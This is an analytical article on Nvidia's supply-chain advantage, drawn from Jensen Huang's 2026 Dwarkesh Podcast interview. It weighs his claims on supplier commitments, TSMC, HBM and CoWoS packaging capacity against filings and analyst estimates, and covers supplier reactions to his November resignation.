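# Nvidia's supply-chain moat: Jensen Huang's account on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and the evidence

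## The interview and the companies that make an Nvidia system

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, leads the market for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. It started in 1993 with graphics chips. It designs chips and whole computer systems but owns none of the factories that make them. In the spring of 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive at the time. They first discussed whether relying on other companies' factories leaves Nvidia exposed or protects it.

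The Dwarkesh Podcast's interview *Jensen Huang* (2026) came out on 15 April and runs about an hour and 43 minutes. Huang, who had led Nvidia since its founding, resigned on 12 November, and the company announced it that day.

In *Jensen Huang*, Patel spent the first 16 minutes on the supply chain. He spent the next 25 on TPUs, the AI processors that Google designs for itself, and whether they would weaken Nvidia's hold on the market. He then asked why Nvidia does not rent out computing power as a cloud company. The longest stretch, about 37 minutes, was an argument about selling AI chips to China. In the last eight minutes, Patel returned to the shortage of factory capacity and asked why Nvidia keeps to one chip architecture.

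Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, thought that Huang's answers on competition and China were unconvincing. When Huang said that no shortage of parts lasts more than two or three years, Patel replied that other guests sometimes told him the exact opposite, and that he lacked the technical knowledge to judge between them. Huang answered that Patel was talking to the expert. Huang's company also sells the systems, which is reason enough to check his answers against company filings and outside estimates.

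Patel asked about Nvidia's moat. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that stops competitors from taking a company's customers or profits. Because the advantage has to last, a better product is not a moat if a rival can match it next year, and neither is a full order book if the customers would leave as soon as another supplier had stock.

Nvidia had a large business to protect. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026, up 65% in a year, including $193.7 billion from data centres. Kantrowitz called it the world's largest company. Its financial year ends on the last Sunday of January, so fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026 and mostly covers 2025. The interview took place in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended on 26 April according to NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q*, its quarterly report to the regulator. Revenue that quarter was $81.6 billion. In the third quarter,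 which ended on 25 October, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion, slightly more than double that of a year earlier.

The fourth quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2027 has an extra week, as secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes. Nvidia's forecast of about $130 billion for that quarter is 12% above third-quarter revenue, but the increase in revenue per week is closer to 4%.

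### From a design file to a data centre

Patel opened by tracing how an Nvidia system gets made. Companies that supply Nvidia are called upstream, and those that buy, run or use its systems are called downstream.

Nvidia's part of the work is designing the chip. Its engineers use computers to produce what Patel called a GDS2 file, a drawing of every layer of the chip in a standard format. About 31,000 of the company's 42,000 employees work in research and development, according to its annual report (NVIDIA, 2026), and it spent $18.5 billion on research in fiscal 2026. Many other companies can also produce a design file. Nvidia lists AMD, Intel and Huawei among its competitors, along with large cloud companies that have chip-design teams, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet.

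The file goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the world's largest foundry and makes Nvidia's AI processors. It prints the circuits onto wafers, discs of silicon 12 inches across, and each wafer yields dozens of usable processor chips, or dies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks where the world's AI chips and their parts go, estimates that a wafer costs roughly $18,500 for the manufacturing process used for Nvidia's Blackwell processors and about $20,000 for the newer 3-nanometre process. TSMC also makes the switch chips that pass data between the processors.

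Nvidia has almost no alternative to TSMC for making its advanced chips. Analysts often credit TSMC with about 90% of the world's capacity for such chips. Epoch AI uses a range of 85% to 95%, because the usual figure may include an older process than the ones AI chips now need. Nvidia names Samsung as a second foundry, but it also warns investors that bringing in a new foundry means extra expense, production delays or both. Samsung is therefore of limited help to a company that is short of wafers this year.

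A processor also needs memory close by, or it sits idle waiting for data. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Three companies supply it to Nvidia: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. By Micron's figures, the HBM market grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

TSMC then joins the processor dies and the memory stacks in one package, using a method it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). According to Epoch AI, virtually all high-end AI accelerators use CoWoS, whoever designed them. So TSMC dominates the production of the dies and also controls the standard method of packaging them. Nvidia has begun some advanced packaging in the United States with Amkor and SPIL, though it said in its 2026 annual report that this work would still be ramping up over the coming year.

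HBM must arrive before packaging can start, so a late delivery holds up processors that TSMC has already made.

Contract manufacturers then mount the packages on boards, add networking, power and cooling, and build racks, which are cabinets of servers that work together as a single computer. Nvidia says the companies that assemble, test and package its final products include the Taiwanese firms Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn) and Wistron, as well as Fabrinet. Foxconn and Wistron are also setting up assembly of Nvidia's AI supercomputers in Texas. Nvidia has more room to move work between suppliers in assembly than in any other manufacturing step.

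The racks go into data centres. By 17 November 2026 Nvidia was shipping its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, to the cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and to CoreWeave and Nebius, two younger companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. All of them need buildings, electricity and cooling to run the racks, and Nvidia controls none of those.

Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer leaves TSMC's production line about ten weeks before Nvidia sells the accelerator, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Those are the intervals when nothing is delayed. Nvidia says it has waited more than 12 months between order and delivery for some supplies. It therefore has to order parts long before it knows exactly what its customers will buy, and a shortage of any one component can hold up the sale of the whole system.

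### Why owning no factories could be a weakness or a strength

Patel's first question started from a view he called potentially naive, that Nvidia is in a sense a software company because it sends a file to Taiwan and other companies do the manufacturing. Share prices of software companies had crashed because investors expected AI to commoditise software, making one company's program as good as another's and leaving only price to compete on. Patel asked why Nvidia should be spared.

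At the end of fiscal 2026 Nvidia had $10.4 billion of property and equipment on its books, less than 5% of a year's revenue. A challenger can have TSMC make its chips, if TSMC accepts the order, instead of spending decades learning to make them itself. Nvidia's challengers already do this. Epoch AI tracks four leading designers of AI accelerators (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon), and the main chips of all four use the same two generations of manufacturing process, 3 and 5 nanometres, and draw on the same supplies of packaging and memory.

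Rivals also have a strong incentive to challenge Nvidia. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, was 71.1% in fiscal 2026, on revenue of $215.9 billion and costs of $62.5 billion. Nvidia therefore spent about $29 to make what it sold for $100, and a rival with the same costs could charge $50 and still keep $21. When a margin this high lasts for years, something is keeping rivals out, but the margin alone doesn't show what.

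Huang replied that the design is the hard part. He said Nvidia's job is to do "as much as necessary" and "as little as possible" to turn electricity into the output of AI models. Nvidia leaves to its partners whatever they can do, and he called the remaining work "insanely hard". On this view, owning no factories is a choice about where to focus effort, and is little evidence of how easily someone could replace the company. He did not quantify the difficulty at that point in the conversation. In its letter to shareholders, Nvidia similarly counts the confidence that customers get from CUDA, its software platform for programming its processors, among its "deepest moats".

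Patel then tried the opposite reading. Even a rival with an equally good processor would need wafers from TSMC, memory from one of three companies, and packaging capacity. If Nvidia has already bought most of what those suppliers can make, the rival cannot get what it needs to build its processor. On this reading, the shared factories that made Nvidia look replaceable give it an advantage, because it ordered earlier and in larger quantities.

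As evidence, Patel cited Nvidia's supply commitments, the purchases of parts and manufacturing capacity that it has promised its suppliers. He said they were almost $100 billion in the latest filings, and that SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, expected $250 billion. He asked whether this was really Nvidia's big moat for the next few years. Even the lower figure is about one and a half times what Nvidia spent on making its products in fiscal 2026. By the third quarter of fiscal 2027, the commitments had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer.

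Which reading is right matters because it affects how long Nvidia's advantage will last. A lead in design and software would last until a competitor caught up, while control of scarce parts would stop being an advantage once suppliers had built enough capacity for everyone.

Patel's description of the components as "locked up" also overstates Nvidia's hold on them. Nvidia's list of risks for investors includes a lack of guaranteed supply, suppliers failing to meet their commitments, and foundries putting a competitor's orders ahead of its own. It warns that rivals, some with more money and some with their own factories, could keep it from buying enough foundry capacity and scarce materials. Lawyers write such lists to be exhaustive, and a listed risk is not a forecast. But Nvidia is more firmly committed than its suppliers are. It has placed orders it cannot cancel and paid premiums and deposits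 to secure capacity, yet it may not get all the parts it needs. If demand drops, it has to pay for parts it cannot sell.

Huang accepted part of Patel's theory, saying the commitments were one of the things Nvidia can do that are hard for someone else to do. But he spent most of his answer explaining why suppliers had been willing to expand for Nvidia.

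## Huang's answer: suppliers invest because Nvidia can sell the result

Patel's idea matters most for a rival whose chip is good. Suppose a company designs a processor that runs AI models as well as Nvidia's, at half the price, and large customers want it. The company asks TSMC for wafers and the three memory makers for HBM, but all four have promised most of their output for the next two or three years. New factories would also take years to build. The company can ship only as many processors as its scarcest part allows, so customers who need computing power this year keep buying from Nvidia.

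Nvidia would only have to tie up one sufficiently scarce component to hold the rival back. If the market works this way, customers pay Nvidia's high prices because its systems are the ones they can get, whether or not they are the best. Nvidia would also be able to renew this advantage each year by using the profit on its scarce chips to reserve the next year's supply.

Huang agreed with Patel that other companies would struggle to match Nvidia's commitments, but he said suppliers build for Nvidia because they have seen how much it can sell.

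### Orders, and factories that suppliers build on a forecast

Huang said that some of the commitments are explicit and some are implicit. The explicit ones are the orders Patel had mentioned, which oblige Nvidia to pay. The implicit ones are factories and machines that suppliers pay for themselves, because Huang persuaded their chief executives that there would be a market. Nvidia owes nothing for these, so "commitment" is a slightly odd word for them, and they don't appear among the supply commitments in Nvidia's filings. Outsiders have no good way to tell how large they are.

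In March 2026 Huang had given another podcaster, Lex Fridman, a more detailed account of how he persuades suppliers. In Fridman's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang says he visits the chief executives, tells them what will happen in the coming quarter and the coming years, draws pictures and takes their questions. Then he asks each for several billion dollars of capital investment. He says they agree partly "because they trust me". About 200 suppliers contribute to a single Vera Rubin rack, which has at least 1.3 million components.

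One of his examples was rack assembly. Nvidia used to ship its computers in parts, and technicians put them together inside the data centre. The newer racks, which hold 72 processors, are too dense for that, so manufacturers assemble them and ship them whole, at two or three tons each. Manufacturers have to run the racks to test them, which takes a lot of electricity. Huang roughly estimated that an industry producing 50 gigawatts of these computers would need about a gigawatt of power in its own factories each week. So when Nvidia changed its design, its partners needed new power supplies and new ways of working, and Huang flew out to explain why the expense was worth it.

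A supplier takes a considerable risk when it builds a chip or memory factory, which costs billions of dollars before it makes anything and has to run for years to earn the money back. Even a large order covers only part of that time. If demand collapses once the order runs out, the supplier is left with an expensive factory and falling prices. Its managers need to know whether customers will still be buying in five years, and they can't learn that from a purchase order for next year. Huang told Fridman that several memory makers took this risk about three years ago, based on a forecast for HBM that at first "sounded ridiculous".

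In the interview with Patel, Huang himself asked why suppliers would invest for him and not for someone else. He answered that they know he can buy what they make and "sell it through my downstream". A memory maker that expands for Nvidia is therefore relying on demand from both the cloud companies that buy Nvidia's racks and the AI developers that rent them.

### How Nvidia shows suppliers the demand

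Huang uses GTC, Nvidia's annual conference in San Jose, to give suppliers evidence for his forecasts. He told Patel that he brings everyone together so that the companies upstream can see the companies downstream, and both can meet the start-ups building AI products. By his count, several hundred chief executives came to his March 2026 keynote. He admitted that part of every keynote is "a little torturous" because it comes across as a lesson, but said this was deliberate. He wants suppliers to work out for themselves how much demand is coming, and when.

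He has made the same case in Taiwan. In a later conversation with Fridman, published as an edited Chinese transcript in 华尔街见闻's *黄仁勋谈中国 AI 公司*, he explained a keynote he had just given there. He said that if Nvidia was going to make and sell trillions of dollars' worth of computers over the next few years, Taiwan's whole industry would have to take part. The companies would need to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, so they first had to understand what was coming and what they would gain.

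The wide guest list at GTC fits Huang's picture of AI as a "five-layer cake". Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) lists the layers as power, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it, so someone who pays for an AI application indirectly pays for memory chips and electricity. Huang says Nvidia has partners in all five. A memory maker sees orders from a handful of chip designers, while Nvidia can also ask cloud companies and model developers what they plan to spend, which makes its forecasts useful to suppliers.

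Huang described Nvidia's role as turning electrons into tokens, meaning that it turns electricity into the small pieces of text or other data that an AI model reads and produces. For a supplier, this implies a prediction about sales. If tokens keep becoming more valuable, customers will keep buying machines that produce them, and those machines need wafers and memory. At this point in the interview, Huang supported this prediction only by comparing tokens to molecules, some of which are worth more than others, and he gave no figures.

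Huang's rule of doing "as much as needed, as little as possible" explains why he has to persuade so many people. When Patel asked why Nvidia doesn't run its own cloud, Huang said he considers whether anyone else would do the work if Nvidia didn't. He was certain that nobody else would have written cuLitho, Nvidia's software for the heavy calculations involved in printing chip patterns. Clouds, though, would appear without Nvidia running them. He leaves factories to other companies on the same principle, so Nvidia can't increase production unless its suppliers agree. A single reluctant supplier can hold up the rest.

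"Just as there's cash flow, there's supply chain flow," Huang then told Patel, adding that nobody will build a supply chain for a chip design if its "business churns are low". He did not define churn, but he seems to have meant what accountants call turns, the number of times a year that a company sells its stock and orders again. For example, two customers might each order $1 billion of memory. One sells its systems and repeats the order every three months, and buys $8 billion of memory over two years. The other takes the full two years to sell its systems and buys only $1 billion. Even if both have excellent chips, only the first gives the memory maker a reason to build a factory.

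This led to his largest claim, that if Nvidia's next several years were "a trillion dollars in scale", it had the supply chain to do it. He could have meant a total or a yearly figure. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the second quarter of fiscal 2027. With the first and third quarters and the forecast for the fourth, the year comes to about $424 billion. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) that management expects growth of roughly 75% in fiscal 2028, which would mean about $740 billion. Those two years alone would exceed a trillion dollars, so the claim now looks modest if he meant a total, though yearly revenue would still be well below a trillion.

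The forecasts come from Nvidia, which wants to sell the systems, so they are weak evidence about supply. The reported results are better evidence. Quarterly revenue rose 42% between the first and third quarters of fiscal 2027. More expensive products may account for some of that growth, but Nvidia still needed many more parts to achieve it, and its suppliers delivered them.

### A moat, or the result of one

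Huang's reply complicates the theory it was meant to support. If suppliers build for whoever can sell the most, Nvidia's hold on parts depends on whatever makes customers want its systems, such as its software or chip performance. By the same reasoning, suppliers would also build for a rival whose systems sold just as quickly. Nvidia's supply position would then reflect a moat elsewhere in the business, and would weaken when that moat did.

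But Huang also told Patel that adding chip or packaging capacity takes two to three years. A rival whose product became popular today might have to wait that long for enough parts. Because Nvidia releases a new generation of systems every year, the rival would then be competing against later products. Nvidia would also have spent those years delivering systems, and suppliers look for such deliveries when they decide where to invest next. So control of supply can extend a lead in demand by two or three years, though it could not replace one.

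Huang did not mention an important difference between explicit and implicit commitments. An order reserves output for Nvidia, but a supplier that builds a factory only because Huang persuaded it to can sell the output to anyone. Nvidia's main rivals use the same kinds of parts, so a memory plant built this way can supply Google just as well. Some investments are more specific, and an assembly line fitted out for Nvidia's racks may be hard to use for anything else. But for the scarcest parts, implicit commitments help Nvidia grow without doing much to keep rivals out, and if anything they make more parts available to those rivals.

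Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, asked Huang in March whether Nvidia gains the most from scarcity. Huang did not deny it, and replied that Nvidia was the largest company in the field and had planned well, upstream and downstream. A month later, he told Patel that demand running ahead of supply was "a good condition" for an industry, and obviously better than the opposite. A company with huge orders it cannot cancel would naturally prefer shortage to surplus, and it also has a reason to encourage its suppliers to build a little less than the market might take.

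Dave Friedman, who writes about the financing of AI computing, thinks the advantage is stronger than this. In *Jensen Huang on Anthropic, OpenAI, China, and demand for inference tokens*, he calls the moat "informational, not contractual". He thinks suppliers invest because Huang has personally taken them through the demand he expects, and because they trust Nvidia more than anyone else to buy their output. He considers this the best argument that competing chips face a limit unrelated to engineering. Suppliers won't pay for a second expansion on that scale until they see as much demand for a rival's chips as for Nvidia's. The rival can't show them that demand because it can't make the sales without the parts.

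The circular problem Friedman describes is a real obstacle for a start-up, but a sufficiently large buyer can get around it by promising to take the chips before anybody makes them. The big cloud companies are especially well placed to do this, because they design processors for their own use and can show suppliers their spending plans. As Patel pointed out, the AI developer Anthropic had announced a deal for several gigawatts of Google's TPUs days before the interview. Memory makers can learn about demand for TPUs from such announcements, just as they can learn about demand for Nvidia's chips from its keynotes.

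"Informational, not contractual" also separates two things that work together, since the information was believable largely because of the contracts. Every chip company has a motive to exaggerate future demand, because suppliers that build too much have to cut their prices. The suppliers know this, so a confident forecast alone is weak evidence. Huang's forecasts carried more weight because Nvidia placed binding orders alongside them and would lose a great deal of money if he was wrong.

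Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, takes a position between Patel's and Huang's. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, he accepts that the commitments and the investments they encourage help Nvidia a lot, and that a new competitor would struggle with parts of this. He calls it a big edge in the medium term but doesn't think it would be a sustainable moat against serious competition. That fits the timing of new factories. A delay of two or three years is temporary, but it is worth hundreds of billions of dollars in sales at Nvidia's present size.

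Mowshowitz's second objection is harder to answer. He asks why Nvidia has been short of chips for so long if Huang can get his whole supply chain to expand with a few years' notice. He thinks Huang keeps asking for too little because Huang expects AI to change the world less than Mowshowitz himself does. Suppliers may also have only partly believed Huang and built less than he asked for. Huang told Patel that he was already saying the same things five years earlier, and that some companies were persuaded later than others, so his persuasion had limits. Either way, the shortage that Patel saw as Nvidia's protection was also costing Nvidia sales.

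### TSMC and the missing contract

Losing TSMC would hurt Nvidia more than losing any other supplier, and Huang described the relationship as based almost entirely on trust. He told Patel that the companies had worked together for nearly 30 years and "don't have a legal contract". They settle matters by what he called "rough justice", in which he sometimes gets the better deal and sometimes the worse one, but he said he could depend on TSMC completely.

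The relationship with TSMC began when Nvidia was small and had few options. In the conversation that 华尔街见闻 published, Huang recalls repeatedly calling TSMC's American office and leaving messages that nobody answered. He finally wrote a long letter to Morris Chang, the founder. Chang phoned one evening, and Huang remembers thinking that Nvidia might survive after all. Huang was won over by Chang's willingness to say plainly when TSMC could not do something. Huang said chipmaking involves too many unknowns for the two sides to agree on every detail in advance, so a company is really choosing whom to work with.

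Huang's remark about having no contract can hardly be literally true. Patel had described the purchase commitments in Nvidia's filings as covering foundries, memory and packaging, and a purchase order that both sides have accepted is normally a contract. Huang probably meant that no overall agreement fixes prices and quantities for years ahead, though he didn't say so. Nvidia does have long agreements with at least some suppliers. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in November that its supply agreements extend to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala.

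Companies can work together for decades on loose terms if each has more to lose than to gain from a quarrel. TSMC would risk one of its largest customers, and Nvidia would risk its supply of processors. Mowshowitz adds that both would still benefit across a very wide range of prices. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, so it could pay TSMC considerably more and remain highly profitable. They have to agree on how to divide that surplus, and each has a strong reason to settle. But Mowshowitz also points out that Huang would have praised the relationship in the same words even if it were bad.

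The arrangement is a problem for the view that supply is Nvidia's moat, because Nvidia can't enforce goodwill in court as it could a reservation of capacity. If TSMC gave a competitor a larger share of its next factory, Nvidia could complain and bargain, but might have little other recourse. Trust between two companies also depends partly on the people who built it, and one of those people has now left.

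### After Huang's resignation

Nvidia's board chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that Huang's resignation on 12 November followed the disclosure of "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct". Colette Kress, chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Dylan Martin, 2026) reports that the board is considering internal and external candidates for the permanent post. On 17 November Huang said publicly that he would be willing to return. Hours later, Jones said the board did not intend to reinstate him.

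Suppliers spoke most frankly just before the announcement, when Huang's departure was only a possibility. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Asian supply chain prepares for life after Huang* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes an executive at a Taiwanese supplier who said his company would support whatever capacity Nvidia needed, but that "the new CEO may not be as aggressive as Jensen". He feared his company's expansion could slow if a successor was slower to secure manufacturing capacity. An official at a South Korean chip company said Huang had always been accessible on business matters, and that the company's biggest question was whether his successor would keep the relationship as favourable. TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung did not immediately respond to Reuters.

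Two anonymous people are a small sample, but their remarks support Huang's account better than anything he said himself, because suppliers have no obvious reason to flatter a man who is about to leave. Both assumed that capacity decisions depended partly on him. The Taiwanese executive's worry also shows that Nvidia and its suppliers influenced each other. He worried more that Nvidia would stop pushing suppliers to grow than that they would abandon Nvidia.

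Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, told Reuters that Huang could take a technology his engineers believed was possible and turn it into a product to which all of Nvidia committed resources. Suppliers could therefore see orders coming well in advance, he said, and were willing to keep up with demanding specification changes. If Kuo is right, a successor must both maintain friendships in Taipei and Seoul and make Nvidia's plans firm enough for suppliers to rely on.

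Others expected little to change soon. Armina Rosenberg of Minotaur Capital, which holds Nvidia shares, told Reuters that Nvidia had finished designing its products for the next year or two and that suppliers were already making them. She said a change of chief executive would not alter what customers plan to spend in 2027. Ryan Fedasiuk, an outside expert cited in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA CEO Exit Puts Asian Chip Supplier Capacity in Focus* (2026), expected little effect on TSMC. Investors were calm too. Shares in Nvidia's main Taiwanese manufacturing partners rose on 9 November, when Huang's future was already in doubt, as Joseph Chen reported in *Nvidia's Taiwan partners rally despite Jensen probe* (2026). TSMC's shares fell 2% on 12 November, which is not unusual for a single day.

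On the earnings call of 17 November, Kress gave investors the reassurance expected of a company in Nvidia's position, telling them that she and her colleagues had spoken to customers, suppliers and partners, and that "they're all 100% behind us". She added that TSMC's leadership was at Nvidia's offices that week. Kerravala concluded that Nvidia had shown it can carry on without its founder for now, but had not shown who will set its direction. He has long argued that its moat is the combination of systems, software and supply chain, and he thought this view was holding up in its first real test. But he wrote only a week into that test, and the quarter Kress was reporting had ended 18 days before Huang left.

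The visit from TSMC is better evidence than the reassurance, but senior people might come either because all is well or because they want to find out whom they will be dealing with. The companies also have ties that never involved the chief executive. Huang told Fridman that Nvidia employs about a thousand people in Taiwan, including engineers who work on wafer manufacturing, packaging and testing, and that it plans to hire 3,000 more. The current staff know their counterparts at the suppliers and handle most of the daily work with them.

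By early December only three weeks had passed, and the supply chain takes far longer than that to change. Nvidia has waited more than a year for some parts, so shipments in the coming months will mostly reflect decisions Huang and his suppliers had already made together. A loss of confidence would appear first in suppliers' plans for factories opening in 2028 or later.

It might be hard to recognise even then. In November 2026 Nvidia announced new agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to support additional capacity at both companies, which make substrates, the layered boards on which chip packages sit. The agreements appear to show that suppliers are still willing to expand for Nvidia. But if a new chief executive had to sign a firm agreement for every expansion that Huang could have obtained with a forecast and a drawing, Nvidia's explicit commitments would rise, and the weaker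 relationship would look stronger in its accounts.

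## Chip packaging and optical parts: shortages Nvidia tried to clear in advance

When Patel asked whether suppliers could keep up with Nvidia's growth, Huang's main example of success was chip packaging. He said that "people aren't talking very much about CoWoS anymore" because the industry had "swarmed the living daylights out of it" for two years and doubled capacity several times. He thought "we're in fairly good shape" now. He gave optical parts as an example of doing the same thing before a shortage arrives.

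### How CoWoS works, and why it ran short

An AI processor exchanges data with its memory over thousands of separate connections, and the wiring on an ordinary circuit board is too coarse to fit that many into the space available. A CoWoS package instead places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring, and signals between them travel only a few millimetres. The interposer sits on a substrate, which connects the package to the rest of the computer. The name is short for "chip on wafer on substrate" and follows the manufacturing steps. TSMC makes interposers on a wafer, attaches the chips, cuts the wafer up and mounts each piece on its substrate.

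The industry counts packaging capacity in wafers per month, which doesn't account for package size. Engineers measure that size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about 858 square millimetres. In October 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was mass-producing five-reticle packages and developing nine- and 14-reticle versions, according to the transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. By area alone, a 12-inch wafer has room for 16 five-reticle packages but only five 14-reticle ones. Each larger package holds more computing power, but TSMC gets fewer packages from the same number of wafers.

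TSMC is also developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel that wastes less space at the edges. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held the day after the interview came out, Wei said the company was building a pilot line and expected production a couple of years later.

For years, hardly any products needed CoWoS. Phones and laptops use cheaper packages, and few processors used HBM, so TSMC had little reason to build many CoWoS lines. Huang told Patel that CoWoS and HBM were "rather specialty" for a long time. Orders for AI processors jumped in 2023, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. TSMC could make more processor dies by converting production lines that also made chips for phones and computers. It had no similar packaging lines to convert, so CoWoS capacity limited how many AI processors it could deliver.

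### From about 15,000 wafers a month to 130,000

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so every figure is an outside estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* collects year-end estimates from the trade press and analysts. For later years, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) cites the Taiwanese outlet TechNews. It puts capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and says TSMC plans to double that by 2028. Monica Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) relays market talk.

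| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 (later forecast) | about 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 (market talk) | at least 200,000 | Chen |
| By 2028 (plan) | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

Huang's description of the growth in capacity is accurate. Capacity grew four to six times from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, a little more than two doublings, and has roughly doubled again in 2026 if the later forecast is right.

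There is also some evidence that Huang helped to cause TSMC's expansion. According to a Morgan Stanley note reproduced in iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*, TSMC decided to add 20,000 wafers a month of 3-nanometre capacity after Huang visited Taiwan to secure supply for Nvidia's Rubin processors. Because more dies would need more packaging, the analysts raised their forecast of CoWoS capacity from 100,000 wafers a month to at least 120,000. This fits Huang's claim that TSMC now expands packaging at the same rate as chip production.

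But the CoWoS shortage was comparatively easy to relieve. In July 2026 Monica Chen reported that packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive. Wei says a new wafer factory takes two to three years to build, and another year or two to reach full output. Packaging also costs much less. TSMC said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment that year, with 70% to 80% going to advanced chip production and only 10% to 20% to packaging, testing, mask making and other items together. When Patel started to say that some bottlenecks are easier than others, giving CoWoS as his example, Huang cut in to say that the hardest one was plumbers and electricians.

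Nvidia has reserved a large part of the new capacity. In *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, Zuhair cites a DigiTimes report that Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of what TSMC could process. Epoch AI estimates that total supply was about 580,000 to 625,000 wafers in the year to November 2025, so Nvidia's booking for 2026 is roughly a third larger than the supply for all of TSMC's customers a year earlier. If TSMC's capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026, Nvidia's booking would be nearly 70% of the year's total.

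### Whether the shortage is over

Forecasters have already predicted the end of this shortage too early. In June 2025 DIGITIMES thought a CoWoS shortage in 2026 was relatively unlikely, because American export rules would reduce sales of AI chips to China while TSMC and other packaging companies kept expanding. Four months later TSMC's managers told investors that capacity for making and packaging AI chips was very tight, according to VectorShift's summary of the call.

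By spring 2026, the packaging shortage did seem to be easing. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article published a month before the interview, described CoWoS as "tight but easing" and said wafers had become the main limit. Huang's "fairly good shape" was only slightly more optimistic.

In July, though, an analyst asked Wei about competition from EMIB-T, an Intel packaging method that connects dies through small pieces of silicon set into the substrate. Wei replied that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and said he hoped Intel would succeed. His admission deserves more weight than Huang's remark because it is unflattering to tell investors that your own company is holding its customers back. Wei did have a commercial reason to welcome Intel's help, since TSMC earns most of its money from wafers and can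 sell more of them if someone else packages the chips. He might also have wanted to seem relaxed about a competitor.

Other reports support Wei's account. Monica Chen (2026) had written the week before, in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, that Nvidia itself was among the companies still facing shortages. In September, her *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* reported that CoWoS was still short and that Nvidia and Apple dominated TSMC's advanced production and packaging. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* also suggests a shortage, because TSMC would struggle to charge 20% more for packaging that its customers could easily get elsewhere.

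The shortage may still be shrinking. In June, TrendForce (2026) relayed an estimate by institutional investors that supply fell about 20% short of demand, and that the gap would narrow to about 10% by the end of 2026 and further in 2027. That estimate counted 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity at outside packaging companies as well as TSMC's own. However, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that in October TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, although that forecast covered its supply as a whole, not packaging specifically.

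Huang was therefore right that capacity had grown, but wrong if he meant that the shortage had ended. He said TSMC now expands packaging in step with chip production, and Chiam and colleagues describe the same policy. Spare packaging lines would be useless without wafers to fill them. But chips and packaging can grow at the same rate and both still be scarce. If TSMC plans just enough packaging for the wafers it expects to make, then making a few more wafers than planned, or using larger packages, will make packaging the limit again.

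TSMC also deliberately builds less than its customers ask for. Wei told investors in July that he believed every customer's forecast, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Each chief executive expects to win a large share of the market, and they can't all be right. TSMC uses forecasts like Huang's as one input to its own estimate, and checks the progress of data centres so that its chips won't end up in storage. If the more optimistic forecasts turn out to be right, the industry runs short.

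Huang's "we" could also have meant Nvidia. A company that has booked more than half of the supply can be in fairly good shape while a smaller customer is not. CoWoS would then support Patel's theory of the moat, at least while the shortage lasts. But the shortage also gives everyone a reason to find substitutes. Chiam and colleagues report that Amazon's and Google's AI chips are adopting Intel's EMIB to different degrees, and that Nvidia turned to Amkor to package processors meant for China. A large booking at TSMC can therefore delay a rival, but it also helps Intel and Amkor find customers.

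### Why the next shortage could be in optical parts

Huang told Patel that Nvidia was now "prefetching the bottlenecks years in advance", using a computing term for loading data before the processor needs it. His example was the supply chain for silicon photonics, a technology for moving data as light.

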